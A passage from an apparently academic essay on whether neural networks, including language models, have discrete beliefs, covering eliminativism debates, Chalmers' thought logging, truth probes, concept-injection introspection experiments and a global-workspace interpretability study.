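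A third suggestion was that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that dispositions last long enough but are not separate causes. They saw no way to say that Network A's disposition concerning the train contributed to an inference while its disposition concerning the hotel did not, because all of the network's dispositions depend on the same weights.

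Andy Clark proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding a separate part of the brain for each belief. On his account, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called without believing that there had been a crash, but would still have called without believing that cats have fur. This is true however the brain stores the two beliefs.

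Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, answered that Clark's test fails when either of two beliefs would have been enough. If Clouseau relied on his belief about the train but would otherwise have remembered that the hotel was closed, taking away the train belief changes nothing, so the test would wrongly count it as having played no role. Experimenters meet the same redundancy problem in GPT-2, where some attention heads take over when others fail.

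Removing both beliefs would show that they matter jointly, but not which one Clouseau used this time. To learn that, researchers have to look at what was active during the inference. Ramsey and colleagues thought this was hopeless in their networks, but it is a standard experiment in a language model if researchers can identify the relevant contents in its activation vectors.

### Whether beliefs need separate causes

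Tim van Gelder, who gave one of the earliest accounts of distribution, replied differently, and Egan groups his reply with Daniel Dennett's view that beliefs are patterns in what people do rather than causes inside them. On this view, citing a belief shows why an action was reasonable, so no discovery about a person's inner workings could show that they have no beliefs.

Egan thought that this gave up too much. When people say that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was harming her health, "because" seems to mean the same as it does in saying that a fire started because of an electrical fault. Egan therefore kept the claim that beliefs are inner causes, and denied only that each belief needs its own structure in the underlying machinery. Egan compared beliefs to genes. The gene for sickle cell anaemia causes the disease and has a distinct role in heredity, even though the chemical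 structure that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry.

Egan draws partly on developmental psychology to argue that the common-sense understanding of beliefs and desires includes no assumptions about the mechanisms underlying them. By the age of six or seven, children can explain what people do in terms of beliefs and desires, and nothing suggests that they have any opinion about how the brain stores these states.

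In reply to the objection about kangaroos and marsupials, Egan said that a lasting belief could depend on the weights and an active one on the current pattern of activation. Classical theories also treat the two differently, since no one could store a separate sentence in the head for everything they believe. But this doesn't solve the Clouseau problem, because it places his active belief in the activations without explaining which of his lasting beliefs produced it.

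Egan's position also makes common sense very hard to refute. Egan's clearest example of people without beliefs is one in which Martians operate their bodies by remote control. This leaves only a weak requirement for having beliefs, which most neural networks would meet.

Martin Davies set a higher standard for thinking. Someone who knows that Oscar and Elmer are bachelors can infer that each is unmarried. Davies held that thinking requires both inferences to use the same inner state, the thinker's grasp of "bachelor". Distributed networks seemed to lack such states. Smolensky had accepted that a network's patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar differ and share only a family resemblance. Egan replied that common sense requires the two inferences to share an ability, but not a mechanism.

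Stich later came to doubt the original conclusion for a reason unrelated to networks. Even if much of the common-sense view of beliefs is wrong, beliefs might still exist, because people can be badly wrong about things that exist, as ancient astronomers were about the planets. Whether "belief" still refers to anything depends on how words refer. On one theory, a word refers only to what fits nearly everything people say about it, so even small mistakes could mean that there are no beliefs. On another, it refers to whatever people have been talking about all along, so almost no mistake could mean that, and even phlogiston might turn out to be oxygen. Stich decided that no theory of reference settles such cases, so "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. This doesn't affect the narrower question of whether the states that guide a system are functionally discrete.

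### Stored representations or graded dispositions

The two sides of a more recent dispute agree that people have beliefs but disagree about what beliefs are. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe something is to match closely enough a stereotype of how believers act and feel. Someone who believes there is bourbon in the cabinet will tend to go there to make a Manhattan, and will feel disappointed to find only rye. On this view, belief comes in degrees because a person can partly match the stereotype. Schwitzgebel's examples include a person who slowly loses the ability to recall an acquaintance's name, and one who sincerely says that all races are equal but behaves otherwise. There may be no yes-or-no answer to whether these people really have the belief.

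In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend the opposing view that a belief is a representation that the mind stores and uses in a certain way. They explain the in-between cases by separating storage from access. A name can be fully stored in memory but hard to retrieve, or available for recognition but not recall. They also hold that people store beliefs in separate *fragments*, which can contradict each other. On their account, the person with racist habits has an egalitarian belief that guides speech and a racist one that guides quick reactions, such as crossing the street.

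Schwitzgebel asks whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an experimental question. If "there are eight planets" is stored and the other claim has to be inferred, people should take longer to judge the second. A dispositionalist could accept that result but would have no particular reason to expect it. But one can explain almost any inconsistency after the fact by appealing to fragments, so that explanation needs support from tests like this one.

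Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that a belief is either stored or not, but access to it can vary, much as a JumpReLU autoencoder separates whether a feature is present from how strong it is. Graded behaviour is therefore poor evidence for or against discrete states, since systems with and without stored items could both produce it.

### Logging a language model's attitudes

Researchers can look directly at where a language model stores information. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that they aim for *thought logging*, a running record of the propositions a system takes to be true, aims at or considers probable. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A list of active concepts would not distinguish an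 instruction to kill humans from an instruction not to, since "kill" and "humans" could be active in both cases. Nor would it show whether the system predicts a disaster or wants one.

Chalmers divides attitudes into *occurrent* ones, which are active now, and *dispositional* ones, which are inactive but available. In a neural network, the activations encode occurrent attitudes and the weights encode dispositional ones. A log of a system's attitudes would mostly have to cover occurrent ones, because anyone who believes p arguably also has a disposition to believe "p or q" for every q, so a list of dispositional attitudes would be infinitely long.

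The division weakens one of the arguments from 1990. Ramsey and colleagues rejected the idea that activation patterns are beliefs, partly because a network has only one pattern at a time. A language model has many activation vectors at once, one for each token at each layer, and on most views each vector carries several contents. These vectors could therefore be many simultaneous thoughts, but they could not be the belief about kangaroos, which has to last when nobody is thinking about it.

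For lasting beliefs, the closest parallel to Henry's nap is a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers describes. They gave the language model GPT-J the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations in one place at a time and found that certain activations in a middle layer were especially important for recovering "Paris". Changing the model's weights in such a layer can make it answer "Rome", and the edited model also recommends flying to Rome to see the tower.

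Even common sense doesn't expect beliefs to change strictly one at a time. Egan points out that someone who forgets having unplugged the phone must also forget that anything is unplugged. Similarly, an edit that makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should change related outputs, as it did with the advice about flights. But the edit changed too little, because the model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when the prompt was "Rome has a tower called". Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could say that the model stores the two directions, from tower to city and from city to tower, in separate fragments. Schwitzgebel could say that it only partly believes that the tower is in Rome. Either way, the researchers edited something narrower than the belief that English speakers would express with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

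Occurrent propositions may be easier to find. Chalmers describes work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name and country the model has bound together. Combining the three gives propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". This works only for a few kinds of fact that the researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended, but they mostly find concepts rather than propositions. Chalmers rules out the possibility that every proposition has its own unit.

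Thought logging assumes that there are attitudes to log. Smith doubts claims about features because a system can behave correctly without representing the rule it follows, and the same doubt applies to beliefs. Chalmers replies that thought logging requires neither a language of thought nor a human-like mind, since even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal in some sense. This notion of an attitude is so broad that networks can easily have attitudes, but having them is then no evidence that those attitudes are functionally discrete.

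### Whether internal evidence is enough

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation: internal states should carry information about the world, affect behaviour, take part in sensible reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training. Their main example is the Othello model. A probe read the state of the squares from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing those activations to change a piece also changed the moves the model chose.

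Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have representations but leave open whether they have beliefs and desires, which also require stable tendencies to act. They find the evidence from games for such tendencies suggestive but inconclusive. None of their five conditions requires that a system can lose one representation and keep the rest, so a model could meet all five and still be the sort of network that Ramsey and colleagues described.

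Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that examining a model's internal states alone can identify beliefs. A probe that separates statements a model treats as true from those it treats as false might be detecting what philosophers call *acceptance*, which is treating a claim as true for a practical purpose without believing it. A lawyer, for example, may accept during a trial that a client is innocent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To tell them apart, one has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what the system does. Researchers can still run probes in each of those contexts, but a probe's accuracy on one set of labelled sentences cannot establish belief.

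Research on truth also shows that a probe can easily detect something other than what it was meant to. Friedman and Duede report that an early probe, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Later work found two directions, a general one for truth and one that also depends on whether the statement contains a negation. The table shows, in simplified form, where each kind of statement falls along the two directions.

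| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe that adds the two positions classifies affirmative statements perfectly but is useless on negated ones. Tests on affirmative statements alone cannot distinguish it from a probe that reads only the general direction.

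A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), raises a problem that more data might not fix. The philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson argued that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires can make equally good sense of everything an agent does. For example, a chess program that moves its queen may want to win and judge that the move wins, or want to lose and judge that the move loses. If Quine and Davidson are right, there may be no unique set of beliefs and desires for a thought log to record.

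Internal evidence helps with this example. If the state behind the judgement is active in positions where the move wins and inactive where it loses, it is natural to read the judgement as "this wins", and the goal follows from that reading. Chalmers relies on this kind of correlation with the world, as well as on how the system uses a state. This evidence won't resolve every case, because a state that is active for winning moves may also be active for moves that human experts would recommend, and the training data may contain few positions where the two differ.

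### Injected thoughts

The two most direct experiments on occurrent states come from Anthropic and concern its own model, Claude. In the first, reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether a model can report on a state that an experimenter has put there. He told the model that "thoughts" might be injected into its activations. On some trials, he then added a steering vector for a known concept to the residual stream, a method the paper calls *concept injection*. Control trials had no injection. The model had to say whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

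According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials in which a concept was injected, and almost never reported an injected thought on control trials, where there was no injection. A model that tended to say yes would have reported injected thoughts on the control trials too, and a model is very unlikely to name the right concept by luck.

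The timing of the answers matters too, because a model that wrote about shouting before it reported an injected thought about capital letters could have inferred this from its own text. In Lindsey's "all caps" example, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought immediately. It also described the thought as "overly intense", but Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments that the prompt encouraged.

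When the method works, the model gains one piece of content, reports it, and otherwise carries on with the conversation. This resembles Henry's change of belief, except that it involves an active thought rather than a lasting belief. But the experimenter chose the vector and added it as a separate item, so the result cannot show that the model's ordinary states consist of separate items. On about 80% of trials, the added content was not available for report.

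Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without identifying it, and then guessed common, concrete words such as "apple". The models also needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to name the right concept. On this account, the model might be detecting a sign that its state as a whole is abnormal, rather than a separate thought. This would fit the evidence that real activation vectors lie in basins and that artificial ones differ from them.

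Training narrows the gap but does not close it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work by Rivera and Africa, whose trained models detected up to 95.5% of injections and identified 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in training. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that correctly reported an injected thought about a volcano. These models learned to read their own activations much as a probe does, so their success shows that the information is available but does not show that a model without this training uses it.

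Injecting two concepts at once would be a better test of separateness. If a trained model identifies each concept 71% of the time and neither affects the other, it should name both about half the time (0.71 × 0.71). A much lower rate would mean that the two concepts interfere with each other.

### A workspace for reportable concepts

The second experiment looked for contents that were already in the model. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published in July 2026. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which most brain processing is automatic, and a small part enters a shared "workspace" where a person can report it, reason with it and use it for many other purposes.

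They looked for this part with a tool called the *Jacobian lens*. As MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains, the lens measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. In an invented example, a small increase in the first entry of a vector raises the later score of "France" by 3 times the increase in one context and by 1 times the increase in another, for an average of 2. The effects of the second entry are +2 and −2, for an average of 0. The direction for "France" is then (2, 0), and a vector of (1.5, 4) gives a reading of 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 4 = 3. The second entry adds nothing to the reading, although it affects the output in both contexts.

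Gurnee and colleagues call the representations that the lens finds the *J-space*. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space occupies a band of intermediate layers. The two neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory and wrote this commentary after several exchanges with Lindsey while the research was under way, so it is an informed assessment but not an independent replication.

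The J-space is a small part of the model's state, but swapping a few of its word directions between two concepts changed the model's answers far more often than swapping the rest of the vector. In another experiment, the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space. Anthropic reports that the model still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but lost what the company calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

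The swaps are good evidence that an occurrent concept can be functionally discrete, because an experimenter can replace one concept with another and get the corresponding change in what the model says. Anthropic also reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. This is close to what Davies required, a single state used in many inferences, and a distributed network seems to have learned it without anyone designing it in. However, the separation is imperfect, since in 41% of the swaps the new concept did not reach even the model's top five answers.

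The method also favours word-sized items, because it looks for one direction per word in the model's vocabulary. It could not have returned a list of whole propositions. "France" is a concept rather than a belief, and finding it in the J-space does not show whether the model is asserting, denying or imagining something about France. The lens therefore gives Chalmers a log of concepts, but not how they combine into propositions or what attitudes the model takes towards those propositions.

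The J-space also does not contain all the information stored in the model. Claude could recall simple facts without it, so stored information can affect an answer without passing through the workspace. For a model in Clouseau's position, finding "train" but not "hotel" in the J-space would suggest which belief the model was using, and replacing "train" with something else would test that interpretation. But the model's information about the hotel could still have affected its answer.

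Dehaene and Naccache's theory of the brain also predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly, in an all-or-none event they call *ignition*. Swapping concepts and blocking the J-space cannot test this, because neither shows what happens at intermediate strengths. A better test would be to strengthen one concept in small steps and record the strengths at which the model can first name it, reason with it and use it in an unrelated task. If all three abilities appeared at the same strength, the concept would be entering the workspace as a unit. If they appeared at different strengths, the result would be closer to Schwitzgebel's view that a state can be present for some purposes and not others.
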